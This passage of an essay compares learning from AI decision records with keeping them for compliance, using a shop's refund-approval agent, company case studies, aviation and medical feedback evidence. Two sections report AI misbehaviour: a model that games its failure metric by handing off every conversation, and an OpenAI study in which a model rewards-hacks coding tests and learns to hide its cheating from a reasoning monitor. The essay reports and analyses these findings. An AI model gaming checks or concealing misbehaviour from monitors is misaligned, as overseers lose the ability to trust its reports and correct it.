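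Keeta trained the first version only on past conversations that had passed a screening for mistakes. It passed more simulated cases than the untrained model (93.0% compared with 79.0%) but also had more confirmed failures (6.42% compared with 5.59%). Jiang and colleagues explain that imitating good records taught the agent the procedures but not how to avoid the errors it made when acting on its own.

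In *Evidence-in-the-Loop*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) used records to find the weak part of a customer service system that selects answers from a help database. For 309 questions, the right article was among the top 50 search results 96.8% of the time, but the system ranked it first only 56.3% of the time. Switching to another language model changed the final accuracy by less than one percentage point, so the team retrained the ranking component. On 200 sessions set aside for testing, accuracy rose from 86.5% to 88.5%, a difference of four sessions that could be due to chance. After launch, reviewers judged 89.5% of the new system's sessions correct, compared with 79.0% for the old one, but the two systems differed in many other ways.

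*Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Airbnb collected labels from support staff as part of their normal work. Staff chose between two suggested replies, said whether they had used a suggestion and why, checked whether the retrieved information was relevant, and reported missing knowledge. In a US pilot, helpfulness rose by 8.4% and staff's use of the suggestions by 4.5%. The time between model updates fell from months to weeks. The shop could similarly collect labels from the reasons its reviewers give.

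All three accounts come from the companies that built the systems, and companies have less reason to publish attempts that failed.

### When training produces clean records

An operator that trains its agent to avoid recorded failures may get cleaner records without better decisions. Jiang and colleagues saw this when they tried a different training method on the same failures. The resulting model had confirmed failures in only 1.88% of conversations, slightly fewer than the version Keeta released. It achieved this by handing conversations to a human in the first turn, which left an inspector little to criticize, and it passed only 15.1% of the simulated cases.

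Jiang and colleagues attribute this to a training method that failed with so few examples, and there is no sign that the model was trying to hide anything. Still, a company that looked only at the failure rate would have released the model. Keeta's tests avoid this by giving equal weight to the failure rate and the share of cases passed. They also count a simulated refund only if the simulated business system carried it out, whatever the agent wrote.

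Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI found more direct evidence of concealment in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). They trained a model on programming tasks where it could cheat, for example by making the tests pass without solving the problem. The model often wrote its plan to cheat in its reasoning, where a second model could detect it. When the researchers penalized reasoning that revealed such plans, the model eventually learned to keep cheating without mentioning it.

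The shop should therefore not reward the agent for reasoning that looks good. If it trains the agent, the reward should depend on facts that the agent doesn't write, such as who owns the order and what payment the gateway recorded. It should also keep some cases only for testing, as Keeta does. Changing the reviewer's screen avoids the problem because it doesn't train the model.

### Evidence from aviation, medicine and software

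Airlines have learned from routine records for decades. Flight-data monitoring software scans data from ordinary flights for events such as overly fast approaches. Analysts look for patterns across many flights, and the airline changes its training or procedures in response. Confidential crew reports add what the instruments can't record, such as why a pilot misunderstood an instruction.

The risk of dying on a US commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, according to the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a group of government and industry experts that analyzes accidents and incidents. The team's work contributed, as did new aircraft and regulations. Without a comparison group, nobody can say how much of the improvement came from learning from records.

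Medicine has much better evidence, because researchers have tested audit and feedback in randomized trials. In these programs, somebody measures how often health professionals follow a recommended practice and tells them the result. The Cochrane review of this research, updated in 2025, includes 292 studies. On average, the share of care that followed the recommended practice rose by 6.2 percentage points (95% interval 4.1 to 8.2), but the effects varied widely. Before weighting, the median improvement was 2.7 points and the middle half of the results ranged from 0 to 8.6, so in about a quarter of the comparisons feedback brought no improvement or made things worse. Feedback seems to work best when there is plenty of room for improvement and when it includes a specific plan of action.

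Many software companies hold blameless reviews after a failure. Engineers write down what happened, what caused it and what they will change, assuming that everyone acted reasonably given what they knew. Google's book *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) describes the practice and traces it to health care and aviation. The evidence for it is mainly companies' own accounts, which don't give a reliable estimate of its effect. In the refund case, reviewers would ask why approving the refund after nine seconds seemed reasonable to E-07. They would identify the screen as a cause much faster this way than by asking who made the mistake.

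The medical evidence applies most directly to the shop's reviewers, who are also professionals receiving feedback on their work. Learning could be more effective for an agent, because the shop can easily replay its decisions and a repair reaches every copy at once, whereas each doctor has to change their own habits. But a bad repair also reaches every copy, so the shop needs to test repairs on old cases first. Confidential reporting applies only to the people around the agent, because a pilot can explain a mistake that nobody else noticed, but an agent's explanation of its own behavior is much less reliable.

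### Which is the better reason?

The main argument for learning from records is that it brings benefits every day, while an audit may happen once a year or never. The shop's sample suggests that about 40 of the 2,000 refunds approved each month go to the wrong order. If the new screen stops seven out of eight of these, it prevents about 35 mistakes a month, which saves the shop $2,800 at the earlier estimate of $80 per mistake. Checking the 400 sampled refunds cost about $1,600, at $4 each.

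Learning also requires a better record. The shop could not have found this problem without the lookup's result, what the reviewer's screen showed, and the later discovery that the order was wrong. None of the legal texts and drafts compared earlier requires all three.

The first argument for compliance is that a legal duty gives a company a reason to pay for records before it knows what it will learn from them. The medical trials and the failed tests on new tasks show that the benefits of learning are uncertain, and a company under pressure may cut a project with uncertain benefits.

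A legal duty can also require a complete record, including decisions the company would prefer to forget. A company that keeps records only for its own benefit will probably study the mistakes that cost it money. The shop loses money on wrong payments but may save money when it wrongly refuses a refund. Treating later customers better does little to help the customer who was refused, who needs a record of the decision to challenge it.

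Learning is therefore the better guide to what a record should contain, while compliance is the better reason to keep every record intact and let outsiders check it. The shop probably has no AI-specific duty to log its refunds, so learning is also the more practical reason for it to start keeping records.

### Where the two aims conflict

To learn from mistakes, a company needs people to speak openly about them. Reviewer E-07 might admit to approving most refunds without reading them because the queue is too long. The admission would help the shop fix the workload, but the shop could also use it to discipline E-07, and a customer's lawyer could use it against the shop. Reviewers who expect their admissions to be used in these ways will say less.

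The two aims also require different amounts of data. The shop can learn more about patterns from 400 carefully checked refunds than from 10,000 entries that nobody has labeled. But a customer who complains needs the record of one particular refund, which is probably not among those 400. The shop can do both fairly easily by recording every refund and labeling only a sample.

AWS recommends keeping debugging logs for 7 to 14 days, the operational logs used to study incidents and recent trends for 30 to 90 days, and compliance logs for one to seven years. Deleting logs on this schedule saves money and exposes less personal data, but 90 days is too short to catch problems that emerge slowly, so a company would still need to keep a labeled sample for longer.

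Aviation deals with the conflict over openness by separating candid accounts from official records. US pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which removes names before sharing the reports. The aviation regulator, the FAA, may not use the reports to punish anyone, except in cases of accidents or crimes. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty even if the FAA learns of it another way. The FAA gives similar protection to data from approved flight-data monitoring programs. US law also bars National Transportation Safety Board accident reports from being used as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

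Under these protections, an airline must still keep maintenance records and carry flight recorders, and a pilot can't erase a violation by reporting it.

The shop could divide its records in a similar way. The decision record would contain the facts of every refund, including who approved it, and would be available to auditors and affected customers. Reviewers' explanations would go into separate notes without names, kept by someone with no role in discipline. The shop can promise not to use the notes against its staff, but a court could still order it to hand them over because, unlike pilots' reports, they have no special legal protection.
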